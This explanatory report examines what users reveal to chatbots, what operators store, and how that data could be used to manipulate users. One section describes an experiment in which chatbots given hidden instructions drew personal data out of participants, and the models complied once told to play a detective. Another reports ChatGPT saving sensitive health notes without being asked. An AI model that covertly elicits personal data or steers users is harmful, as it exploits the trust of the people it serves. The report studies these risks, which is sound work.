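# Personal data and manipulation in chatbot services: what conversations reveal and how operators could use it

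## Search queries, chat conversations and the meaning of manipulation

A chatbot service, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta AI, is a website or app where a person writes to a large language model and gets an answer in ordinary prose. A large language model is a program trained on huge quantities of text to continue a piece of writing. The company that runs the service, called its operator, controls the model, the standing instructions the model receives, the stored conversations and any advertising. People use these services for help with homework and code, and also to discuss their symptoms, debts and quarrels.

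OpenAI, which operates ChatGPT, announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 and later gave advertisers the same number. The number of distinct people may well be lower, and no reliable public estimate of it exists. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, an OpenAI study from 2025 counted signed-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so a person with two accounts could be counted twice.

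The company that stores a conversation also writes the replies, so it could use what a person confides to influence that same person. That worry is really a chain of five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. People disclose more to a chatbot than they would type into a search box.
2. The operator keeps what they disclose, both in logs and as "memory", meaning facts that the service saves from past conversations and feeds into later ones.
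3. The stored text reveals more than the person said, because a model can infer unstated things from it.
4. The operator has reasons to exploit this knowledge. Advertising is the obvious one: OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* put ChatGPT's advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch.
5. Steering by dialogue works. Steering here means shaping replies so that the user becomes likelier to choose what the operator or a sponsor wants.

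Some links in the argument matter more than others. An operator could still steer people with generic sales talk even if they disclosed nothing unusual. But if steering did not work, the stored conversations would still be a privacy problem, though hardly a manipulation problem.

### Where the worry comes from

Researchers described most of this chain before ChatGPT existed. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Laura Weidinger and colleagues listed the exploitation of users' trust among the harms they expected from language models. They wrote that people may reveal thoughts, opinions and emotions in conversation that would otherwise be hard to access, either because they treat a human-like chatbot as they would a trusted person or because they know it isn't a person and can't look down on them. In their example, a user asks what to cook for dinner, and the chatbot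 replies that it depends on the user's mood and asks how the user is feeling.

They labelled all this an "anticipated risk" and said its likelihood still needed study. The steering part had a technical precedent in a 2017 agent built by Lewis and colleagues, which simulated whole continuations of a conversation before choosing its next message, so as to draw a desired response from its human partner. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) has since provided some evidence for the point about judgement. It reports interviews with 20 people in the UK who live with mental health conditions and had turned to language models for support. Their reasons included freedom from judgement and control over how fast to open up. The interviews show that some people have this motive, but the sample is too small to estimate how common it is.

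In December 2024, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn named this worry the "intention economy" in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. While the older attention economy sells advertisers a person's time in front of a screen, an intention economy would sell the person's plans and the chance to shape them. Penn told the University of Cambridge to expect "a gold rush for those who target, steer, and sell human intentions". Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Beware the Intention Economy*, lists plans as small as picking a hotel and as large as picking a political candidate. It describes the method as a close reading of technical and critical papers, some of them unpublished. The work is therefore a forecast of where research and business are heading, and it doesn't measure whether anyone has been steered.

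More recent statements focus on the second and fourth links. In Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, warned that the more a system knows, "the easier it will be to make escalating requests for private details". According to the same article, few rules directly govern chatbots that use what people confide in them to change those people's minds.

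### What search engines know and how they influence people

Search engines are a useful baseline for comparison with chatbots because they have collected intimate questions for decades. A search company records the query, the time and the result the user clicked. It can usually estimate the user's location from the internet connection, link searches to an account if the user has signed in, and track the user on other websites that carry its advertising or measurement code. A search company can therefore hold a detailed profile of a user without any conversation.

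An accident in 2006 showed how much search queries alone reveal. AOL, then a large American internet provider, posted a file of searches on its research website for academics to use. World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006) counted 21,011,340 new queries from 657,426 accounts over three months. AOL had replaced each name with a number. Every line held that number, the query, the time and the site the user visited next, according to eWeek's *AOL Screw-up Causes Search Data Spill*. AOL's spokesperson called the release "a screw-up".

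The numbers did little to hide users' identities. *New York Times* reporters looked at the searches of user 4417749, which included "numb fingers" and "60 single men", and noticed queries about landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in one subdivision and several people named Arnold. They traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed they were hers when a reporter read some of them to her, according to Schneier on Security's *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006). Other users had typed very private queries, such as "depression and medical leave" and "fear that spouse contemplating cheating", which appear in the *Times* passage in *The NY Times puts a face on one of AOL's victims* (2006).

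Arnold's search log could also mislead, because she often looked up her friends' illnesses. Anyone who read it as a medical record would have concluded that she had diseases she did not have. Someone reading a search query has to guess the situation behind it, but a person who writes three paragraphs to a chatbot about a friend's diagnosis usually says whose diagnosis it is.

Search companies can also influence what people choose, both by selling advertisers labelled spots near the results and by deciding how to rank the results. Ranking matters because people rarely look far down. In an analysis of about 300 million clicks, 91.5% fell on the first page and 32.5% on the first result.

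Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested how the order of search results affects voters in five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. They published the results in 2015, and Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield*, written testimony to the US Senate. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates in a real election and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine that listed 30 real web pages, and answered the same questions again. Everyone in an experiment could open the same pages, and only their order differed. Some participants saw pages that favored one candidate at the top, while others saw pages that favored a rival there.

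In the first four experiments, Americans answered questions about the 2010 Australian election, so that hardly any of them would start with an opinion. The participants in the fifth were Indian voters during India's 2014 election. The counts in the table cover only people who saw a biased order.

| Experiment | Chose the favoured candidate before | After | Relative rise | Rise in percentage points | Showed no awareness of bias |
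|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, plain bias | 31 of 68 | 46 of 68 | 48.4% | 22.1 | 75% |
| San Diego, light mask | 30 of 68 | 49 of 68 | 63.3% | 27.9 | 85% |
| San Diego, stronger mask | 30 of 68 | 41 of 68 | 36.7% | 16.2 | 100% |
| US, online | 701 of 1,400 | 961 of 1,400 | 37.1% | 18.6 | 91.4% |
| India, during the election | 728 of 2,150 | 805 of 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 99.5% |

To create the "mask", the experimenters moved one page that favoured the rival up to fourth or third place, so that the first screen looked mixed.

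People usually quote the relative rise. Epstein and Robertson called it "vote manipulation power" (VMP) and defined it as (x′ − x)/x, where x is the number who favoured the target candidate before the search and x′ the number after. It gives a larger number than the change in percentage points; in India the two figures were 10.6% and 3.6 points. Still, a shift of 3.6 points among voters who already knew the candidates well, after an average of under five minutes of searching, could matter in a close race. For a two-person race, they estimate the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn as W = i × u × VMP, where i is the share of voters who are online and u is the share of those online voters who are undecided. With 80% online, 10% undecided and a VMP of 25%, W is 2%. With the Indian VMP of 10.6%, W is below 1%.

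The experimenters asked about votes right after the search, and they acknowledged that the effect might fade within hours. They also asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people, so they probably undercounted those who noticed the bias. Noticing it seems to have offered little protection, though. In the American online study, the 120 people who spotted the bias shifted by 45.0%, against 36.3% for the rest, but the sample was too small to prove that awareness makes the effect stronger. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018), by the same group, reproduced the basic result, with a shift of 39.0% in new experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries.

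None of this is evidence that a search company has done it. Epstein conceded this in Communications of the ACM's *Search Engine Agendas*, where Google's head of search, Amit Singhal, also insisted that the company had "never ever re-ranked search results on any topic" to manipulate users. Experiments can show that a method of manipulation works, but establishing whether a company has used it requires evidence of the company's conduct. The same distinction applies to chatbots.

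### How a chatbot builds a reply

A search engine ranks existing pages, while a chatbot writes a new answer. When the user sends a message, the service assembles one long text for the model to read. This typically begins with the operator's instructions, often called the system prompt, which set the tone and rules and are normally hidden from the user. Next may come saved memories, perhaps that the user has two children and is looking for work, and anything the service has just looked up, such as web pages or product listings. The conversation so far comes last, ending with the latest message. The model then calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow. The service picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The calculation depends on billions of numerical settings that the developer fixed during training. An operator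 can therefore change an answer by rewriting the instructions, by choosing which memories or listings to insert, or by training the model differently, and the user sees only the finished reply. In Epstein and Robertson's experiments, users could still find the less favoured pages by scrolling down, but a chatbot's reply has no lower-ranked entries where users could find an option it left out.

### Manipulation, persuasion and coercion

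Influence of this kind is not necessarily manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) offers a definition that fits this case well. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert when its targets are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking themselves what moved them. By contrast, people generally know when someone is trying to persuade them by offering reasons they can weigh, or to coerce them by removing options until only one sensible course is left.

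Suppose a man asks a chatbot which mattress to buy, having told it last month that his back hurts and that he is afraid of losing his job. A persuasive reply would recommend the sponsor's model for its firmness and longer guarantee, and disclose that it costs $300 more and that the maker pays for the placement. He could check those reasons and discount them. A coercive service would release a refund it owes him only as credit towards the sponsor's mattress. A manipulative reply would warn that cheap mattresses leave some people too sore to work, without mentioning his fear, the sponsor or the cheaper model's good reviews. Each sentence may be true, but he buys the expensive mattress believing that he simply thought it over.

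Susser and colleagues therefore treat deception as only one form of manipulation, alongside playing on emotions and exploiting common mental shortcuts, such as the tendency to judge prices against the first one seen. They are more lenient towards "nudges", which are changes to the setting in which people choose. They don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it helps people reflect. They think placing healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified.

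It is debatable whether manipulation must be hidden. Some philosophers define it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, which would include an open guilt trip. Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts to hide the influence. The wider definition seems more useful for chatbots, because a reply can openly press on a known fear and still work. Influence then counts as manipulation if it bypasses a person's own judgement, either because it is hidden or because it exploits a weakness. "Persuasion" also needs a wider sense, since experimenters use it for any attempt, honest or not, to change a belief or choice by communication. Manipulation is then one kind of persuasion.

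Susser and colleagues wrote about targeted advertising and social media, and one of their examples shows that a company may know people's weaknesses without there being proof that anyone used that knowledge. In 2017 an Australian newspaper published internal Facebook documents on the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed" or "defeated". Facebook said that it had never targeted advertisements that way, but did not deny that it could.

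### What "against the user's interests" could mean

People who allege manipulation usually also claim that the person ended up worse off. "Worse off" could mean at least four things, and each needs a different measure.

- **A worse product.** The user buys something that suits the stated need less well than an alternative the chatbot could have named. To show this, someone has to judge quality independently of the sponsor.
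- **A higher price.** The user pays more than the same thing costs elsewhere, or more than the seller would have charged a customer it knew less about.
- **Lost time.** The chatbot keeps the conversation going beyond what the user came for. This is hard to measure, because people also linger over conversations they enjoy.
- **A choice the user would reject once informed.** The user learns who paid, what the reply left out and which personal facts shaped it, and no longer stands by the decision.

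A person can be manipulated without ending up with a worse product. If a chatbot steers a man with a bad back towards a sponsor's mattress, that mattress may really be the best one for him. Susser and colleagues would still object, because they see wasted money as a symptom of a deeper harm to autonomy, the capacity to decide for reasons that one recognises as one's own. In their view, even a manipulator who tricks people into eating well and exercising does them this harm.

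Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that this link is an assumption. They argue that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims a technology reduces autonomy has to test for it. Their objection doesn't affect the first three yardsticks, since prices, product quality and minutes can be measured without settling what autonomy is. It matters more for the fourth. To find out whether the man with the bad back would still want his mattress after learning how the recommendation came about, a researcher has to tell him and ask again.

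## What people tell chatbots and how a chatbot can draw out more

The argument starts with the claim that people disclose more to a chatbot than they would type into a search box. A disclosure is any personal information that a user puts into a conversation, whether or not the chatbot asked for it. Operators hold nearly all the conversations, so outside researchers rely on surveys and the few conversations that users have published or donated.

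### What real conversations contain

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) was an early measurement of what people tell chatbots. It used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildChat's makers had gathered the conversations by offering free access to anyone who agreed to share their chats. The researchers drew 5,000 conversations in English, at most one per internet address, and had GPT-4 sort them into 21 kinds of task. They then ran a commercial Microsoft program that flags names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifying details.

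The program flagged such details in 48% of translation conversations and 16% of those about editing code. Personal details appear even in these tasks because people paste in whatever they are working on, such as a private email or a file of code with its author's name at the top. One conversation contained a real passport number. Across all tasks, the program flagged something in more than 70% of queries, but that figure overstates how many people identified themselves. Most flags marked the names of people or organisations, and WildChat contains a lot of fiction, where the program could not distinguish invented people from real ones. It also wrongly flagged scraps of computer code as web addresses.

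Detectors of this kind miss a lot too, because they look for text with a recognisable form, like a surname or a card number. A question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk contains no such text, but it reveals drug use. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 look for sensitive topics as well. It found hobbies and habits in 8.7% of conversations, healthcare in 4.1% and politics or religion in 0.7%. Almost 15% of queries touched on something sensitive that wasn't an identifying detail, such as drug use or sexual preferences. These topics matter more than names for steering users, because an operator usually has an account holder's email address already and learns from the conversation what that person wants or worries about.

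WildChat's users were probably not typical. Some may have used it to keep erotic stories, or attempts to break a model's rules, off their own OpenAI accounts. All had agreed to share their chats, which may have made others more careful.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by collecting conversations that people had already had. Three hundred ChatGPT users used their right under European privacy law to request copies of their chat histories, then donated the copies. The histories ran from December 2022 to January 2026 and held about 138,000 conversations. GPT-4o labelled the personal data in them, and its labels were 79% accurate when compared with those of human checkers.

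Users revealed something personal in 35% of the conversations, most often about locations, family and friends, or health. The rate passed 50% when people discussed health or mental health, and also when they wanted help with a job search or an email, since a CV, for example, needs a work history. Personal data appeared in more than 35% of individual exchanges when users treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% when they treated it as an adviser or assistant.

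The share of participants who revealed something personal also grew over time, from 60–70% early in the data to over 90% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Heavier use could explain part of that rise, because people who chat more have more occasions to reveal something personal. Everyone in the sample had at least 100 conversations, so the 35% figure applies to committed users and may not hold for people who open ChatGPT once a month.

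Most chatbot use is fairly mundane. An OpenAI study summarised by Karnam and colleagues classed most conversations as practical guidance, information seeking or writing. But a few conversations about personal matters are enough to reveal a good deal about someone, and many people have had them. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey in which 47.0% of respondents had used ChatGPT for advice on health and wellness, 35.3% for personal finances, 26.7% for mental health support and 12.7% for legal guidance. The same respondents expressed clear reservations about chatbot privacy.

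### Search and chat compared

The evidence that people tell a chatbot more than they tell a search engine is indirect, and none of these figures proves it. Testing it would require following the same people in both, or giving them the same problem to solve in each, and no such study seems to have measured personal disclosure. Laboratory work tends to compare machines with people. In *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025), for instance, the same participants answered personal questions from a human, a small humanoid robot and a Google smart speaker, but never used a search engine.

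Some of that evidence counts against the claim. The AOL users of 2006 typed their marital fears into a search box, and many WildChat messages could have been searches, such as a question about what a fee on an HSBC bank statement means. Other messages seem unlikely as searches because they contain very little to look up. One user, for example, wrote "hi i'm feeling lonely" and explained that their parents were divorcing.

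The difference between what people disclose to chatbots and to search engines is clearest in tasks a search engine can't do, such as rewriting a pasted reference letter or quarrel with a friend. For ordinary questions, people may just be giving a different company some of the information they used to type into a search engine. Sixty per cent of participants in Karnam and colleagues' study preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information, and one of Purohit and Heuer's interviewees now asks ChatGPT for advice "before even going to Google".

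### A chatbot built to collect personal data

The users described so far disclosed things mostly while getting help. Elicitation is conversation designed to make a user disclose more than the task needs. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well it works.

The researchers built twelve chatbots by combining four sets of hidden instructions with three freely available models: a Mistral model with 7 billion numerical settings, or parameters, and versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion. The models refused plain instructions to ask users for personal data until the researchers told them to play an investigator or detective building a profile.

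Each of the 502 participants chatted with one randomly assigned chatbot, on any subject they liked. They thought the study was about their experience of chatbots, and learned its real purpose afterwards, when they could withdraw their data. A separate program counted the personal facts in each conversation, using 103 categories, from names to credit card numbers. The last column of the table covers 40 participants whom the researchers caught giving false details.

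| Chatbot | Hidden instructions | Personal data obtained | Confirmed cases of false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Chat normally | Close to none | 3 |
| Direct | Ask openly for personal data in every exchange | Most, level with user-benefit | 16 |
| User-benefit | Answer the request, then ask | Most, level with direct | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Answer, sympathise, tell a short story about someone else's experience, promise confidentiality, and ask | Less than direct and user-benefit, more than control | 4 |

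All the differences in amount were statistically significant except the one between the direct and user-benefit chatbots. Zhan and colleagues plotted the amounts but printed no averages. A press release, King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), gives the figure that news reports often repeat, "up to 12.5 times more". But the control collected almost nothing, so even a modest amount is a large multiple of it. People disclosed their age, hobbies and country most often, and health conditions and income less often.

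Much of the effect seems to come simply from asking. The three data-seeking chatbots asked for personal data about equally often, while the control rarely did. The three differed in how people reacted to the questions. Participants felt that the direct and user-benefit chatbots asked for too much data, and for data unrelated to the conversation. They expressed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% with the user-benefit one. "I felt like I was being interrogated," one wrote. When another participant asked for help with changing jobs, a chatbot responded by asking for their name and age, and they had to repeat the request.

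Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot. Participants rated it the least risky of the three and trusted it as much as the control. They were no more likely to say they had given it false information. The researchers checked these claims about truthfulness against the details participants had registered with Prolific, the recruitment platform. Of 41 people who admitted giving false data and whose answers could be checked, 40 had done so. Of 20 who said they had been truthful, 17 had given answers that matched their records.

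The reciprocal strategy does not draw out the most information, though King's College London calls it the most effective. It may still be the most worrying strategy, because an operator wants accurate information from people who come back, and people who feel interrogated tend to lie or leave. It is also hard to police. Many users want sympathy and patient follow-up questions from a chatbot, so someone who reads the transcript without seeing the hidden instructions might find nothing wrong.

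Model size also made a difference. The 70-billion-parameter Llama obtained more data than either smaller model, and participants rated it no riskier and no less trustworthy, though they complained more that it asked for too much. It often asked several questions at once. The Mistral model tended to stop following its instructions after two or three rounds and just answer what people asked. How well a model follows its instructions may therefore matter as much as its size. The result is weak evidence about how often newer commercial models would accept such instructions.

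In a follow-up, Zhan and colleagues instead gave 50 new participants a form that promised a more personalised chat in return for personal details. Only 12 (24%) filled in anything, while 39 of 40 and 40 of 43 participants had disclosed something to the two most successful chatbots. People also gave less detail on the form. One wrote "I like country music", whereas a participant who wanted honeymoon advice from a chatbot ended up explaining that their mother opposed the marriage. The comparison is uneven, however, because the form came before any help and had a skip button, while the chatbots could ask repeatedly.

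### Why dialogue draws people out

Follow-up questions have the best experimental support, because chatbots that asked them drew out more than the control did. In ordinary use, Karnam and colleagues found personal data in about 60% of conversations in which the user took up a suggestion or question from ChatGPT, and in about 40% of those in which the user passed it over. But they counted supplying requested information as taking up the question, so part of the link is true by definition and the evidence is weaker than it looks.

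Reciprocity is the tendency to share something personal after someone else has. Mireshghallah and colleagues cite 2018 work by Ravichander and Black suggesting that people may match the "disclosures" of a dialogue system. The experiment by Zhan and colleagues only partly supports this. Their reciprocal chatbot used the same approach as their user-benefit chatbot but added sympathy and stories. It obtained less data than the user-benefit chatbot, though more of it was true. Because its instructions combined several techniques, the experiment can't show which of them put people at ease. The stories may not have helped, since a few participants called them "inauthentic".

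Karnam and colleagues found that users disclosed personal data in 26% of exchanges where ChatGPT wrote in a human-like way, for example by expressing feelings, and in 20% of the others. This is a correlation, and the disclosure could easily be causing the human-like reply, as when ChatGPT writes that it is sorry because the user has just mentioned a bereavement.

The evidence that people feel a sense of privacy with chatbots comes mainly from what they say about themselves. Eleven of Purohit and Heuer's 20 interviewees valued an outlet that wouldn't judge them. One felt able to tell ChatGPT things he had held back from his therapist, and another could raise sexual anxiety with Microsoft's Copilot but found it hard to mention to a doctor. They describe privacy from other people, which they can have even if a company keeps every word. Privacy from the company may also matter. In a survey by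 Zufferey and colleagues, which *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises, people who run a language model on their own computer report sharing more in most categories, perhaps because they feel in control of the data. They may also differ from other users in ways unrelated to privacy.

The claim that people reveal more to chatbots because they write more is supported mostly by argument. The 32 participants in *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025) used chatbots to look for datasets and wrote almost all their queries in ordinary language, where a search engine would have accepted a few keywords. Conversations in the donated histories averaged six exchanges. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) adds that small details accumulate across messages, so users find it hard to foresee how much they will have revealed by the end. The claim is plausible,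 but to test it, an experiment would have to vary how much people write while keeping the subject the same.

Familiarity may do more to encourage disclosure than any single feature of the dialogue. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind experiment, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The number of disclosures in their messages rose from day to day in every group, including the one whose chatbot started afresh each day. It rose slightly faster when the chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, a simple form of memory. That group averaged 3.34 disclosures, compared with 3.04 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

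Participants rated their own openness no higher with memory than without, so if they did disclose more, they didn't seem to notice. By the end of the study, participants as a whole also found it more acceptable to share intimate information with an AI system. However, each day had its own assigned topic, which could explain some of the daily increase.

### People who hold back

Most users have limits on what they will tell a chatbot. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, asked 211 UK chatbot users how willing they would be to share various kinds of information if it were relevant to their task. The proportion who answered "not at all" was 93.4% for banking details, 69.7% for personal photos, 65.9% for contact details, 20.9% for medical history and 5.7% for personality and interests.

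The 267 American users surveyed in *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) seemed warier. Their average comfort with sharing personal information was 2.18 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 70.0% were hesitant to share medical information. The two surveys asked different questions, and the American one didn't tell people to assume that the information would help with their task. That may explain much of the gap, since people with a rash, for example, have a good reason to describe it.

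Both groups were most careful to withhold information that a thief could use. Zufferey and colleagues' respondents likewise said they rarely shared passwords and other credentials, though they said the same of their religion and political views. These habits protect people better against fraud than against manipulation, because a salesperson has more use for someone's interests and worries than for a card number.

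People who withhold details tend to get vaguer answers. Many of Malki and colleagues' respondents struggled with this trade-off between privacy and usefulness, and some worried that a company could draw conclusions about them without their knowledge. Only 27.0% had ever removed sensitive details from a message before sending it. Others disguise personal details. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, one participant admitted to being from Europe but wouldn't name the country, and another told the chatbot, "you can call me Knight for now". Researchers who count disclosures in chat logs usually can't tell when a name or age is invented, so their totals include some false personal data.

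## What the operator stores and who else receives it

When someone types "pregnancy test near me" into a chatbot, the operator has a copy of the question and the reply. It can use that copy to influence the same person later only if it keeps the text and can still tell who wrote it. Both depend on the operator's policies and on settings that many users never open. Other companies may also receive parts of the conversation, because their code often runs on the same web page.

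### What goes into the log

The operator records more than the text of a conversation. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated May 18, the company collects prompts and uploaded files, images, audio and video. It also logs the time, the browser, the device and the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and indicates its rough location. From account holders, it collects names, contact details, dates of birth and payment history. If users connect their phone's address book, OpenAI also receives details of people who may never have opened ChatGPT. ConductAtlas's summary of the policy's September 2026 revision lists the same kinds of content.

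Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists more kinds of data, because Gemini can access other Google services and the phone it runs on. Depending on the user's permissions, Google may collect call and message logs, contacts, the names of installed apps, whatever is on the screen, and Search or YouTube history.

Deleting a conversation rarely removes every copy at once. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, then has 30 days to remove them from its systems, except where it needs them for legal duties, security or fraud prevention, or has already detached the text from the account for training. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses another period. But it keeps chats that a human reviewer has looked at for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

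Anthropic, which operates Claude, also removes deleted chats within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. But if its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, it may keep the text for two years and the score from those systems for seven, so a record that the chat looked dangerous may outlast the text by five years.

### Training and human review

Operators also use conversations to train new models. King, Klyman and colleagues, in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 privacy policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default.

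The evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. Amazon did not mention AI training in its written policies, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon might review and keep users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Anthropic used to ask users for permission before training on their chats. It joined the other five companies only because it announced, shortly before the paper came out, that it would start training on chats unless users objected.

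King and colleagues also found that four of the six appeared to train on children's chats, but this finding is less certain. Google said it trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI had no separate rule for teenagers, so the researchers inferred that they treated teenagers' chats like everyone else's. The paper is inconsistent about Amazon, since its text says that teenagers can open accounts and one of its tables says they can't. Microsoft accepted teenagers but excluded their chats from training, and Anthropic accepted only adults.

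The researchers classed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. For OpenAI, this mostly means until the user deletes them. Meta said only that it keeps information as long as it needs it to provide its products, meet its legal obligations, or protect its own or others' interests.

One of the six, Microsoft, has since changed its policy. It released an updated Copilot app on August 18, 2026, and says it does not use prompts, responses or files from that app to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such products. People who still have the old app remain under the old terms, under which Microsoft trains on their chats unless they opt out. Meta users in the United States had no way to opt out when PolitiFact checked in November 2025. The table compares the services' terms, which date from different times.

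| Service and date of terms | Does the operator train on consumer chats? | How long do chats stay? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, May 2026 | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Gemini, July 2026 | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep Activity" | 18 months by default; reviewed chats up to three years |
| Claude, July 2026 | Yes, unless the user turns training off | Up to 30 days after deletion; de-identified training copies up to five years |
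| Copilot, updated app, August 2026 | No, for foundation models | In the chat history, where the user can delete them |
| Copilot, older app | Yes, in most countries, unless the user opts out | 18 months by default |
| Meta AI, 2025 | Yes, with no opt-out in the US | As long as Meta considers necessary |
| Amazon Nova, May 2025 | Apparently | Some indefinitely |

These documents set out what companies allow themselves to do, often using the word "may", and outsiders can't check how much of it they actually do. Defaults matter a great deal because few people change them. King and colleagues also object to OpenAI's label for its training switch, "Improve the model for everyone", which they think is meant to make people feel guilty about turning it off.

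Business customers get better terms than individual users. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, while individual users have to opt out in their settings. Even business customers can't always avoid storage. Some had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data, but since June 2026 the company has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it can detect some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, only by comparing many requests.

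Training on chats is probably a less direct manipulation risk than storing them, because an operator that wanted to steer a particular user would get far more from that user's own log. Training adjusts a model's numerical settings using text from a huge number of people, and the resulting model has no record that a particular account once asked about pregnancy tests. But models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training text, and data used in training is hard to take back. If a user withdraws permission, for example, Anthropic stops training on their future chats but can't remove earlier ones from models it has already trained.

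People also read some of the conversations. Google's reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, judge a portion of Gemini chats and suggest better answers. Google detaches the chats from the user's account before contractors see them, and asks users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to read. Turning off "Keep Activity" ends this review for future chats, but Google's staff may still read them for safety reasons. Under Microsoft's older Copilot terms, users can't opt out of human review.

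Unlinking a chat from the user's account does little to hide who wrote it when the message itself identifies them. King and colleagues cite a *Business Insider* investigation in which contractors for Meta said they routinely saw identifying details in chats. The reporters could identify at least one user from the material they were shown.

### What ChatGPT chooses to remember

Memory carries part of the log into later conversations as short notes about the user. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 of these notes from 80 ChatGPT users. The users had donated their data in the same way as the participants in Karnam and colleagues' study. They too were regular users, and nearly three quarters were men.

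When ChatGPT selects information to keep, it calls an internal tool named "bio" and writes a sentence or two for the tool to store. The researchers searched the donated files for these calls and traced each one to the message that prompted it. They found notes in the files of 65 of the 80 people.

Only 84 of the notes, or 4%, followed a message in which the user seemed to ask for one. ChatGPT wrote the other 96% on its own. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", so they would have missed requests worded differently and may have counted some messages that used these words without asking for a note. These errors could change the figure slightly, but ChatGPT would still have written most of the notes on its own. OpenAI does tell users that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

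Dash and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, classify each note using the definitions in the GDPR, the European Union's main privacy law. It labelled 28% of the notes as containing personal data, such as a name or a detail about someone's finances, and 7% as containing special category data, which EU law protects more strictly and which includes health, religion, politics and sexual life. Health was by far the most common of these subjects. Among participants, 54% had at least one note containing special category data, and 35% had one about their health.

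The 7% of notes that contained sensitive details seems to conflict with OpenAI's policy, under which ChatGPT shouldn't save such details unless the user asks. Seven per cent of 2,050 notes is about 144, so even if all 84 notes that users requested were sensitive, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 other sensitive notes without being asked.

GPT-4o's labels are rough, however. Two of the researchers labelled 100 notes by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but GPT-4o's labels matched theirs only 74% of the time on average across the two legal categories. That much error could easily make a figure as small as 7% too high or too low. The results are good evidence that ChatGPT sometimes saved sensitive details, but they don't reliably show how often.

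The labels for psychological content were more reliable, with 93% agreement between GPT-4o and the researchers. GPT-4o looked for mental states such as emotions, intentions and beliefs, and found at least one in 52% of the notes. One note recorded that the user feared failure, particularly about big career decisions, but most were less dramatic. Nearly three quarters of the psychological notes contained a "desire", a category that covers any preference, wish or goal, while only 14% contained an emotion.

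A helpful assistant needs a list of a user's goals and preferences to avoid asking the same questions every week, but a salesperson would also want that list. For example, a note that a user hopes to change careers but is afraid of failing could help a chatbot give more considerate advice or sell an expensive course.

The notes were mostly accurate. GPT-4o classified 77% of them as restating or paraphrasing something the user had written, 14% as following logically from it, and 9% as having little or no support. Some of those 9% may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o didn't have access to. Others were small inferences, such as when a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. Dash and colleagues could study only the notes, but ChatGPT can also draw on past conversations directly, so the notes understate what it can recall.

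Users can read and delete these notes, but they have to know where to find them. OpenAI has users delete conversations and saved memories separately. Microsoft says that turning memory off in the updated Copilot app stops new notes but keeps the old ones until the user deletes them.

### Other companies on the same page

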